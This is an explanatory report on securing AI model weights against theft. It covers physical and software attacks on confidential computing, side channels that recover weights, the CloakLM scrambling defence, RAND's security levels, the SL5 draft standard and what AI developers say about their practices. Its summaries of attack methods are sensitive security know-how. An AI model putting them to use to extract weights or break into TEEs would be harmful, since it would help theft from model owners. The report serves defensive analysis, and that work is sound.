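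Identifying the machine also helps with a weakness in attested TLS, which combines an encrypted connection with attestation. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect such a connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. None of the seven methods they tested for tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this. Sakurai argues that the better methods fail only if a private key leaks from the TEE. Under her assumptions, which set software flaws aside, leaking the key requires a physical attack, so connecting only to machines listed as being in guarded buildings would prevent it.

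Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) are the clearest change a manufacturer has made since TEE.fail. A machine's owner signs a statement that the machine belongs to it, and the verifier compares this statement with the machine's report. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) proposes a format for these statements. Intel has also released a first tool that extracts the necessary identifiers, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on the company's forum.

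POE shows who claims a machine, but not where the machine currently is. Flashbots warns that a stolen server keeps its identity until somebody resets it or the statement is revoked or expires. A dishonest operator could also move an endorsed server out of the data centre. POE also doesn't measure the hypervisor. Flashbots' scheme, DCEA, does this by comparing the virtual machine's measurements with those of a security chip on the host. This requires access to the chip, which many providers don't offer, and the chip may have flaws of its own.

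### Looking for tampering

The owner or operator can check whether anyone has tampered with the server. They could seal the case, have the server report when somebody opens it, or inspect the memory sockets. This is one of the few options left for servers on a customer's premises, where checking a machine's identity against a list is little help.

Inspections can miss an attack, because the attacker needs the device only until they have extracted the attestation key, which took less than an hour with WireTap. If they then remove the device, a later inspection would find an ordinary server. An alarm has to work continuously and, when triggered, stop the KMS from releasing keys to the server. Every memory repair would also trigger the alarm, so someone trustworthy would have to examine the server before it could return to service.

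Someone could also have extracted the key before the server arrived, perhaps in a warehouse, and sent the server on undamaged. Sakurai suggests resetting, at deployment, any platform data that a thief could use to forge reports, for example with Intel's factory reset for SGX.

Software might detect some devices by checking for slow memory, because the earlier DDR5 device had to slow the memory down. The WireTap team recommended higher bus speeds as one defence, according to SecurityWeek. But De Meulemeester and colleagues built the newest device, DDRop, to run at full DDR5 speed, so a check for slow memory would miss it. They say an attacker can install it in minutes.

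### Memory encryption with freshness and integrity

A lasting fix would change the encryption. If the processor used a new counter value for every write, identical data would be encrypted differently each time, and attackers could no longer identify it with a dictionary of known ciphertexts. If the processor also stored the current counter where the attacker can't change it, it would detect old data. Together, these changes would address the causes of both TEE.fail and DDRop.

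Storing the counters is difficult. An eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, for example, would need an eighth as much memory as the data itself, which is too much to keep inside the processor. The counters would have to go into main memory, where they need protection too. The usual solution is a tree in which each level protects the one below and only the top stays in the processor. Checking the tree takes additional memory reads, which slow down programs that use a lot of memory.

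This slowdown may be acceptable for inference on GPUs, where slower main memory would mainly affect model loading, the bounce buffer and caches kept outside the GPU. But chip makers design server CPUs for all cloud customers, including those with large databases, so they would have to persuade these customers to accept the slowdown or make the feature optional.

Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors. It stores a check value with the data, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM that access memory through a false address. It can't stop TEE.fail, which uses a passive device that changes nothing the check could detect. It probably doesn't stop DDRop either, because if the DDRop device discards a write, the old data and its check value may both remain and still match.

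Changing the software can protect individual secrets. WireTap suggests adding enough randomness to each encrypted block that an attacker can't build a dictionary. Intel could do this for its attestation program, but the developers of every other program in the TEE would have to protect their own keys. This defense also wouldn't stop an active device.

Servers already in use can't get a full repair. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with an update to the processor's internal code, and SC Media reports that no simple software patch can fix DDRop. Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic as of 2026. Until chip makers redesign the encryption, a model owner can release keys only to known processors in buildings it has reason to trust, and keep its most valuable weights off servers that a customer or an unfriendly government controls.

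## Software flaws and side channels

Some attacks on confidential computing need no device on the memory bus. The most serious exploit flaws in the processor's isolation and can give a hostile operator full control of the confidential virtual machine, including access to all the weights. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from timing, memory patterns or electromagnetic emissions. Researchers have used them to recover weights from very small models, but from language models they have obtained only single weights or facts about the model's activity.

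### Taking over the confidential virtual machine

Gu and colleagues cite eight works on flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX. Heckler, a 2024 attack, affects both. It exploits interrupts, signals that make a processor pause a program and run a short handler. The hypervisor normally delivers many of a virtual machine's interrupts. A hostile hypervisor can send one that the virtual machine doesn't expect, timed so that the handler changes a value the paused program is using. The attack let researchers get past password checks and gain administrator rights. Linux developers closed the main route by having the kernel reject the interrupt when it comes from outside the virtual machine.

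RMPocalypse, from 2025, attacks the table in which SEV-SNP records the owner of each memory page. Once set up, the table protects itself from the hypervisor, but this protection was incomplete while the server was setting it up. By overwriting a few bytes during setup, the hypervisor could undo the isolation of the virtual machines that depend on the table. It could then switch a virtual machine to debug mode or falsify its attestation. AMD released firmware updates in October 2025.

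TDXdown, a 2024 attack on Intel's TDX, lets the hypervisor interrupt a virtual machine after almost every instruction and follow its progress, which can reveal a key if the encryption software takes different steps for different keys. Intel had built a countermeasure into the TDX module, but the attack bypasses it by slowing the processor down. Intel corrected the countermeasure in a later version of the module.

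Who has to install a patch depends on where the flaw is. The model owner can fix Heckler by building an image with a newer kernel, approving it and withdrawing the old one. The operator has to install AMD's firmware update against RMPocalypse, and a hostile operator has no reason to do so. The owner can respond only by refusing the key to any server whose report shows older firmware. Even a careful owner remains exposed between the discovery of a flaw and the release of a patch.

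A compromised virtual machine also exposes the GPU it controls, even if the GPU has no flaw. An intruder can use the ordinary driver to copy the weights from the GPU to the virtual machine's memory, and the GPU will encrypt the transfer as it would for the model owner's software.

Researchers have also found flaws in Nvidia's GPUs themselves, including ways to inject code and to spy on another program through shared caches. Gu and colleagues note that these attacks typically require direct access to the victim's GPU, so they become critical if the attacker has already broken into the virtual machine. An attacker who has broken in and only wants the weights would have little need for these attacks.

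### Six data paths to the GPU

Gu and colleagues also checked the link between the processor and the GPU for leaks that an operator could exploit without breaking into the virtual machine. They examined all six data paths to their H100. For the control commands, they also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as an operator could.

| Data path | What the operator can observe | What the operator might alter |
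|---|---|---|
| Control commands to the GPU System Processor | Unencrypted headers, which reveal the type of some commands | Order, repetition or omission of commands |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Approximate size, from the timing | Nothing found |
| Reports of memory faults | When a new fault occurs | Nothing found |
| Shared memory management | Queue pointers and completion signals of the setup channel | The same pointers and signals |
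| Erasing freed GPU memory | The erase commands | Completion signals |
| CUDA, which carries the weights and the model's calculations | Unknown | Unknown |

The control commands leak the most. The driver encrypts their contents but leaves the headers readable, along with a table of the memory addresses where the commands are stored. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find it by looking for a memory page that begins with that page's address. The attacker can then tell from the headers which commands are active, and can often identify a command that takes up several slots by its length.

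The operator can also write to these headers. By changing the pointers to the next command, it might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues present this as a partial loss of integrity and don't report using it to obtain data from the GPU. They recommend encrypting the headers as well.

On the path for shared memory management, an operator could redirect the GPU's security processor to a list of commands that the operator supplied. But the processor checks the signature on each command, so it should reject forged ones. The researchers found no leak in the later channels, whose queues are in protected GPU memory.

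The same security processor can't encrypt, so the message it sends to confirm that it has erased memory the driver freed is unprotected. An operator could presumably forge this message and make the driver treat memory as empty when it still holds old data. The forgery alone wouldn't expose any weights, because the data would remain in the GPU's protected region, where the operator can't read it.

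The researchers timed 4,394 transfer operations through the GPU System Processor. Those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so the timing reveals something about the size of a transfer but nothing about its contents.

None of these findings lets the operator read the model's weights. But the weights travel through CUDA, the only path the researchers couldn't assess. Its code is closed, so an independent check of this path, the most important one for model theft, would require Nvidia's cooperation.

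Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team, but their paper doesn't include a reply. They noticed that newer drivers have two keys for erasing memory, where earlier ones reused a general key. The driver signs the erase commands with one key and doesn't yet use the other, which is meant for encryption. The researchers suspect that Nvidia may encrypt these commands in future.

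### Attacks that reveal the architecture

Side-channel attacks on AI hardware target a model's architecture, its weights or its users' inputs, according to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025). The architecture is often the easiest target, because each type of layer leaves a recognisable pattern of activity. Leaky DNN, for example, inferred the layers of another customer's model from the delays when a GPU switched between that customer's program and the attacker's. DeepTheft inferred architectures from a processor's power consumption.

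A thief who learns only the architecture can't run the model. Many developers publish their architectures, but others want to keep theirs secret. Knowing the architecture can also help with a later attack on the weights, which usually requires knowing which calculation the chip is performing at each moment.

Nvidia's confidential mode removes some of these channels. It assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine, so another customer's program can't alternate with the model on the same GPU, as one did in Leaky DNN. It also turns off the performance counters. But it can't hide how much power a server draws or how long an answer takes.

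### Weights from ciphertext patterns

HyperTheft, published in 2024, tries to recover weights from a model that runs in a TEE on the processor. Like the passive attacks on the memory bus, it relies on repeating ciphertext, but on AMD processors the hypervisor could read this ciphertext without extra hardware. HyperTheft trains a second neural network to turn the ciphertext patterns into weights.

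The method aims to produce a copy that behaves like the original, without matching its weights exactly. Such a copy would be enough for many thieves, but the method becomes harder as the number of weights grows, and a rough copy loses much of what makes a frontier model valuable.

HyperTheft also doesn't work against a model on an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode, because the hypervisor can't read the GPU's memory and the ciphertext in the bounce buffer doesn't repeat. For models on the processor, AMD's newest chips can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, and TDX prevents host software from reading it. The model owners most at risk from HyperTheft are those who run small models on older AMD servers.

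### Weights from electromagnetic emissions

A chip emits faint radio signals that vary with the data it is processing. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used these signals to recover weights from the tensor cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that multiply matrices. Earlier attacks had worked only on the GPU's general-purpose cores.

The attacker needs to know the model's inputs. For each possible value of a weight, they calculate how many bits in the chip's registers would change when the GPU multiplies the weight by a known input. They compare these predictions with thousands of recorded signals. The value whose predictions match the recordings best is probably the right one.

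Horvath and colleagues first tested this on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer whose GPU chip has no cover. They placed a probe directly at the chip while it ran a two-layer image-recognition network, and recovered all 288 of the first layer's eight-bit weights. To make the attack easier, they set three of every four relevant inputs to zero, so that only one weight at a time affected the result.

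Their method needs far fewer recordings than its predecessor, BarraCUDA, which needed millions. The paper gives the average as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. For one weight, about 10,000 were enough when the researchers combined three signals from the same recording. The improvement comes from predicting the combined activity of a group of 32 threads that work in parallel, instead of treating all but one as noise.

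The second test used a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on an RTX 4090, a GPU for gaming PCs. The researchers put an antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, behind glass, and made two million recordings. They tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices in the first layer, and assumed they already knew the seven weights before each one. This left 5,106 possible values for each weight. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

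The attack identified one weight in a model with about a billion, when seven others were already known. Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting the signal at this distance is "not yet practical". Without the seven known weights, an attacker might have to test up to 2^44 combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. An attacker also can't set a language model's inputs to zero, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the user can't choose.

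Neither GPU supports confidential mode. The mode would probably not stop the attack on GPUs that support it, since they still have to calculate with unencrypted weights. A hostile operator could also supply known inputs by sending prompts as an ordinary user. But placing a probe at the chip means removing the heatsink, and a server GPU without proper cooling would soon overheat and shut down. Metal shielding would block the signal at a distance. Against a probe close to the chip, software could shuffle the order of the calculations to make the recordings harder to interpret.

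### Timing leaks between GPUs

GPUs in one server can also leak information to each other when they belong to different customers. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran an unprivileged program on one GPU that repeatedly read its own data from the server's main memory and timed each read. The reads took slightly longer when a language model on another GPU wrote to main memory, because both GPUs used the same memory controller.

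This attack reveals neither weights nor architecture. The length of the slowdown shows how long the model spent on an answer, and Song and colleagues used that to estimate the answer's length. Their estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, provided the program could tell where one answer ended and the next began. With the three larger models, this worked in six of nine attempts. They could sometimes also tell whether a model had refused a request, if its refusals were short.

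The attack required models to keep part of their data in main memory and write to it steadily. It did no better than chance against vLLM with a common add-on that moves KV caches to main memory. The researchers didn't test confidential mode, but the attack may not work there because transfers through a bounce buffer gave no usable signal in their experiments. Putting the two customers on different memory controllers also removed nearly all the signal.

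A related experiment that matters more for weights showed that a program on the first GPU can send about 20 bits per second to the second GPU, with almost no errors, by deliberately varying its memory traffic. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 12,000 years to send, but a 256-bit decryption key would take 13 seconds. If the channel works in confidential mode, a malicious program in the TEE might therefore leak the key despite any limit on network traffic, though it would first have to pass the owner's audit.

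### How far this is from copying a frontier model

| Attack | Model | What the researchers recovered | Access needed | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTheft | Neural networks on the processor | Weights that imitate the original's behaviour | Hypervisor that can read encrypted memory | On for the processor, no GPU involved |
| Kraken, close to the chip | Two-layer image network | All 288 weights of the first layer | Probe at the bare chip, chosen inputs | Not supported by the GPU |
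| Kraken, at a distance | Llama 3.2 1B | One of three weights, with seven others known for each | Antenna 100 cm away, known inputs | Not supported by the GPU |
| Song and colleagues | 0.5 to 14 billion weights | Answer length and some refusals, no weights | Another GPU in the same server | Not tested |

A frontier model may have a trillion weights, more than three billion times as many as the layer that Horvath and colleagues recovered. Its operator also splits it across several GPUs, and an attacker would have to measure each one while it processes many users' requests at once. Horvath and colleagues call extracting a full model challenging, largely because of the computing power it requires.

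They consider fine-tuned models a more realistic target. Many companies adapt an openly available model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A thief could download the original and would have to recover only the additional weights. These still usually number in the hundreds of thousands or more, so the attack would have to improve a great deal.

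Flaws like RMPocalypse are a much greater danger to a frontier model than side channels are, because once an attacker controls the virtual machine, copying a trillion weights takes the same commands as copying a thousand. For now, a model owner gains more from installing patches quickly and rejecting old firmware than from defending against side channels.

### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

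*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes a different kind of protection, which makes stolen weights hard to reassemble. Inference software normally stores a model's weights in layer order, in large contiguous blocks of GPU memory, so someone with a raw copy of this memory can work out where each matrix begins and ends. CloakLM removes this order using only software.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order, so that traffic on the PCIe connection no longer shows the structure of the model. It also spreads each matrix over randomly chosen two-megabyte pages of GPU memory, and it can repeat this shuffle while the model is running. The GPU's address tables record where the pages are, so the inference software works as before. It also floods the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

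CloakLM's threat model is almost the reverse of confidential computing's. Jain and colleagues trust the server's operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers. Their attacker is outside this software and may be another machine in the data centre, another customer's GPU on the same fast links, or a person with a probe on the PCIe connection. An operator who controls the hypervisor could read the address tables and put the pages back in order, so CloakLM can't replace a TEE for a model owner who distrusts the operator.

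Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. They could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from a memory copy within about eight hours, but couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time when CloakLM was used. CloakLM's extra traffic also slowed the copying of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The attack on the PCIe connection was only simulated, because a real one needs special hardware. The target was a small network that sorts images into two classes, not a language model. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

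Shuffling the pages only once, at the start, adds little overhead. The shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic lengthens loading by roughly 1.1 seconds per billion weights. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in individual inference steps. They also call the overhead negligible when the server shuffles again every 1,000 steps, but that is harder to accept. If a step takes 20 milliseconds and each shuffle stops the server for 1.5 seconds, the server loses about 7 percent of its time.

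The security test was also fairly easy to pass. The simulated thief looked for neighbouring pages and tried different orders until the model gave a known answer. A more capable thief could look for statistical similarities between pages, because each two-megabyte page still contains readable weights. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief could compare each page with the public weights to find where it belongs. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy, and that determined attackers may eventually get around the method.

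CloakLM could still complement confidential mode, which leaves weights unencrypted in the memory of GPUs like the H100. An attacker who probed that memory would find scrambled pages, and the operator couldn't reach the address tables. Nobody has tested the combination, and the L40S doesn't support confidential mode. An owner who tried it would probably have to leave out the meaningless PCIe traffic, because it would compete with the encrypted copies that already slow confidential inference.

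## What security standards require

How well a developer needs to protect its weights depends on who might try to steal them. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing and unpatched software to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. It then defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. Later standards have adopted this scale.

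| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of rules for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt them in storage and on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep them only on servers, with their keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Allow access only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Use confidential computing when available, and limit the servers' output in hardware |
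| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolate the network completely, and allow no way to recover a lost key |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, so SL5 requires confidential computing too. RAND says the levels are a guide, not a complete standard or a set of rules for certification. RAND has since used a similar five-level scale for algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind AI models.

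### Three conditions for confidential computing

A developer doesn't meet RAND's requirement just by turning on a confidential mode. RAND sets three conditions:

1. The TEE protects against physical attacks.
2. The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key is never stored anywhere else.
3. The TEE runs only signed code that somebody has specified and audited in advance. This code can output the model's answers, but not the weights, the key or anything else.

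GPUs did not meet the first condition in 2024. RAND judged confidential computing on GPUs to be nascent and perhaps not ready for production, which is why it added "when available". Its experts nevertheless agreed overwhelmingly that the technology was an important next step and feasible in the near term. Nvidia's confidential mode now runs large models on eight GPUs, but Nvidia, Intel and AMD still exclude many physical attacks from their threat models. A developer could therefore argue that the technology RAND asked for is not yet available.

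The second condition conflicts with the usual design, in which a key service outside the TEE releases the key to each approved server. Taken literally, the condition confines each key to one TEE, so the key can decrypt the weights only there. A developer with a thousand servers would need a separately encrypted copy of the weights for each one, and a safe way to get the weights into each TEE. TEEs could check each other's attestation and pass the weights on directly, but it is unclear whether RAND's conditions allow this.

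The third condition is the easiest to meet with attestation and an audited image, although outsiders can't audit the closed parts of Nvidia's software.

SL4 also limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. As an example, RAND suggests capping total output per year at 5 percent of the weights' size. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes per year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, the servers behind the limit could together send about 400 tokens per second, less than a single B200 can produce with a small model. A large public service would need many separately limited groups of servers or a looser limit. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly hinder legitimate use.

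RAND also suspected that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation SL4 requires, though a more specialised service might. It judged that SL5 was impossible in 2024, expected some of the work needed to reach it to take years, and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's top level into detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the draft states that their contributions don't imply endorsement.

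Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing infrastructure. They write mainly for a developer whose models are close to automating its AI research. Such a developer can run its models internally, so their draft prohibits any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks. It therefore offers no design for selling access to an SL5 model over the internet. RAND had also concluded that providing such access needs more research.

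Inside the network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves". Each is an isolated group of servers in one building, not a TEE as the name might suggest, and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits the data leaving the enclave so that copying the weights would take impractically long. Staff have to carry any larger transfer on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set the limit, which will depend on the size of the model.

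Such a limit can't stop something as small as a key. A thief who stole an encrypted drive and then got its key out through the slow connection would have the weights. The developer therefore has to protect the keys as carefully as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations on keys or weights, and suggest splitting secrets so that nobody can act alone.

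### What accelerators must do

In a Weight Enclave, the accelerator must protect the weights even if an attacker controls everything on the host, including the CPU. As in Huawei's Ascend-CC prototype, which Thiergart and colleagues call promising, the host may access the accelerator's memory only while the data there is encrypted. The draft sets these requirements:

- **Identity and keys:** The manufacturer builds an identity key into the chip. A separate secure element stores this and other keys, and the host can't read them.
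- **Attestation:** The chip signs a report of its firmware and settings that others can check without trusting the host. Accelerators also authenticate each other before exchanging data. The developer keeps checking attestation while the system runs and logs the results in a way that reveals tampering.
- **Links:** The chips encrypt everything they send each other.
- **Code:** The chip checks the signature of every program it runs, including the small ones that perform the model's calculations.
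- **Tampering:** Protection covers every part of the chip that holds unencrypted data, including the compute cores and memory. The chip may erase its data when it detects an attack.

Signatures alone aren't enough, because a hostile host could run approved programs in a harmful order. The firmware can check the order, as in Ascend-CC, or the developer can merge many steps into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. Merging programs doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it may make the software more complex.

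Developers have to write these requirements into purchase contracts while the chip is still being designed, because nobody can add the hardware later. Thiergart and colleagues also tell them to test a sample of the delivered chips, for example by trying to read protected memory from the host or load unsigned firmware. Since new security hardware takes years to develop, chips for an SL5 data centre in 2028 would probably have to be in development already.

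### What buildings must do

The building must meet a suitable subset of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors and can't bring wireless devices. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without the highest of five internal clearance levels needs an escort.

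Shielding in the building keeps radio signals from escaping. The server racks need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The rack shielding would help against attempts to recover weights by picking up a chip's emissions from a distance, but not against someone who has opened the rack. Thiergart and colleagues are still asking whether racks need the full amount of shielding. They also question how much assurance a building provides if the developer's own security chief certifies it, as the draft allows.

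### Where current chips fall short

Thiergart and colleagues conclude that commercial accelerators don't yet meet their requirements. They write that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell depend on the CPU's TEE, and that vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. They base this on Nvidia's documentation rather than their own tests.

The point about physical attacks is well supported, but the one about the CPU needs some qualification. Nvidia's GPUs have their own firewall and check their own firmware, but anyone who breaks the CPU's TEE can still control them through the driver. The record of whether the system has passed attestation also depends on this driver, according to Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide*.

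Part of the industry is aiming for less protection than the SL5 draft calls for. In *Attestation in the age of AI*, the Trusted Computing Group, which develops hardware security standards, welcomes accelerators whose encrypted connection ends inside the confidential virtual machine, because this removes the need to trust the host's operating system. Thiergart and colleagues want to remove the need to trust the virtual machine too.

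| Condition | What Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell systems offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against physical attacks (RAND, SL5 draft) | Memory inside the chip package on the H100 and B200, and encrypted main memory | A promise to withstand skilled physical attacks, and main memory that detects old data |
| Key generated and kept in the TEE (RAND) | Release of the key to an attested server | A standard way to keep the key inside through restarts and across many servers |
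| Prespecified, audited and signed code (RAND) | Signed firmware and measured virtual machine images | Full outside access to Nvidia's code |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator (SL5 draft) | A firewall on the GPU that blocks the host | Independence from the CPU's TEE |
| Encrypted links between accelerators (SL5 draft) | Encryption on the B200 and B300 | Encryption in Hopper's eight-GPU mode |
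| Continuous attestation (SL5 draft) | Signed reports, typically checked once at startup | Routine checks while the model runs |
| Control over the order of programs (SL5 draft) | Encrypted commands from the approved driver | A check by the GPU itself |

A developer can close some of these gaps now by buying GPUs with encrypted links and checking attestation more often. Nvidia would have to change the GPU's design to make it independent of the CPU.

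### Guards in place of chip features

A well-guarded building can partly make up for a chip without tamper protection. RAND warns that extra security against one category of attack doesn't compensate for gaps in another, so a better firewall won't stop a break-in. But RAND puts entering a building and breaking into a chip in the same category, unauthorised physical access. The two-person rule also helps by making it harder for a technician to tamper with the chip alone.

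This works only if the model owner can trust whoever controls the building, which rules out the premises of a customer who might steal the weights. RAND also warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

Guards also can't undo tampering that happened before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require inspections of important hardware, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. These inspections could detect an added component, but not whether someone had already stolen the server's attestation key.

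A guarded building does not protect against an intruder who takes over the host's software remotely. Isolating the network makes such an intrusion harder, and limiting the output makes it harder to copy the weights out. A developer could combine these measures with Blackwell GPUs in a guarded building while it waits for better chips. This setup would fall short of the SL5 draft, but an attacker would have to get past the building's or network's defences before exploiting a weakness in the chips.

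### Other guidance from 2025 and 2026

Official guidance is less specific about weights. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 on adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. In early 2026, it was still collecting comments on an outline for one of the planned documents and had not yet released a first public draft of it. NIST says organisations won't have to use these documents. The separate NIST draft by Bartock and colleagues is for engineers, administrators and developers who want to build confidential computing systems.

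ETSI, a European standards organisation, went further in May 2026 with its technical specification *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (ETSI, 2026). It covers the hardware and software that host AI applications in data centres and at the network edge. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification includes services to protect models and inference workloads. Its scope is much broader than weight theft by states.

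The Confidential Computing Consortium has approved a paper that divides adoption into three degrees. Organisations first turn on confidential infrastructure, then connect attestation to their other systems, and finally give each workload its own identity and access policy. The Consortium describes the third degree as a baseline for stronger protection. It also says adopters remain responsible for flaws in the software and firmware inside the TEE. Reaching the third degree doesn't put a developer at any particular RAND level, because the degrees measure how fully an organisation uses the technology, while RAND's levels are based on which attackers it can withstand.

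### Doubts that SL5 is attainable

RAND's experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

Some sceptics in online discussions of AI security ask whether a developer would have at least an 80 percent chance of protecting a model for two years from a state that made stealing it one of its highest priorities. They doubt that any measures, including RAND's, could achieve this, short of never creating the model. RAND's definition of SL5 is less strict, requiring a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations, without specifying a percentage or period. A developer could therefore meet it and still lose its weights within two years.

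Little public evidence is available to settle the question. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can study only the public cases, so they probably underestimate how common and how capable these operations are.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, or whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Developers also have far to go. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the draft's lead author estimated that most frontier developers were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

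Even if confidential computing met every condition, it would be only part of an SL5 defence. RAND asks for eight independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. By that test, the CPU's TEE and Nvidia's GPU protection count as one layer, because an attacker who breaks the TEE also gains control of the GPU protection.

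## What AI developers and cloud providers do and say

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked chip makers to build confidential computing into AI accelerators, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers that support some form of it. It is much harder to establish whether any leading developer routinely uses it to hide its weights from its cloud providers, because a company may research the technology, recommend it or promise to adopt it long before running its best models on it.

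### Calls for better accelerators

In May 2024, OpenAI published a post titled *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which called for GPUs that could prove their identity and for weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU. A developer could then encrypt a model for particular GPUs, and a stolen file would be useless on any others. This goes further than Nvidia's current design, in which the confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU. OpenAI presented the idea as a goal for research and investment, not as a description of its own servers.

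Anthropic made a similar appeal in June 2025. It argued that developers would have to trust much less of the surrounding system if the accelerator had its own root of trust.

A year later, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gave a keynote at an industry summit on confidential computing. In the talk's abstract, Clinton (2026) predicts that within two to five years, software will stop shipping with security bugs because developers will check all their code with models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He calls confidential computing "the control that protects the control" because attackers would gain the same ability to find bugs if the weights of such a model leaked.

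The abstract gives no evidence for the timetable, but the concern about weights doesn't depend on the timetable. The abstract also doesn't announce a deployment, so it is evidence of what Clinton recommends, not of how Anthropic runs its models.

### The loader Anthropic was building

In 2025, Anthropic was also working on its own version of the loader it had designed with Pattern Labs. Most of the inference software would stay outside the protected part, so engineers could change it often. The loader would run in a separate virtual machine and appear to the other software as a "virtual accelerator". It would accept only programs signed by a secure build server, which would ensure that several engineers had reviewed the code.

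This design protects the weights from an intruder who takes over the ordinary inference software, and from a single engineer who tries to add malicious code. It doesn't protect them from the cloud provider, whose hypervisor keeps the loader separate from the rest of the machine. Anthropic acknowledged this, writing that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't yet well established and that until then it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. Nvidia already offered encrypted transfers to its GPUs at the time, but Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips and noted that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing.

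Anthropic suggested two later additions but set no date for either. The loader could limit how fast data leaves the server. It could also refuse to run a request unless a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had signed it. This check would prevent an intruder on the inference server from using the model without its safeguards.

### What Anthropic's security standard covers

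Anthropic makes its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company manages the most serious risks from its models and groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic applies the third level, ASL-3, to its most capable models and aims to make them "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, directed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. One of them was a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, sets out which attackers the standard should stop:

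| Attacker | Does ASL-3 aim to stop them? |
|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, hacktivists and corporate spies | Yes |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |
| States that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten other groups with state-level resources | No |

Anthropic writes that stopping the excluded insiders and states would take more investment in security than it has achieved so far.

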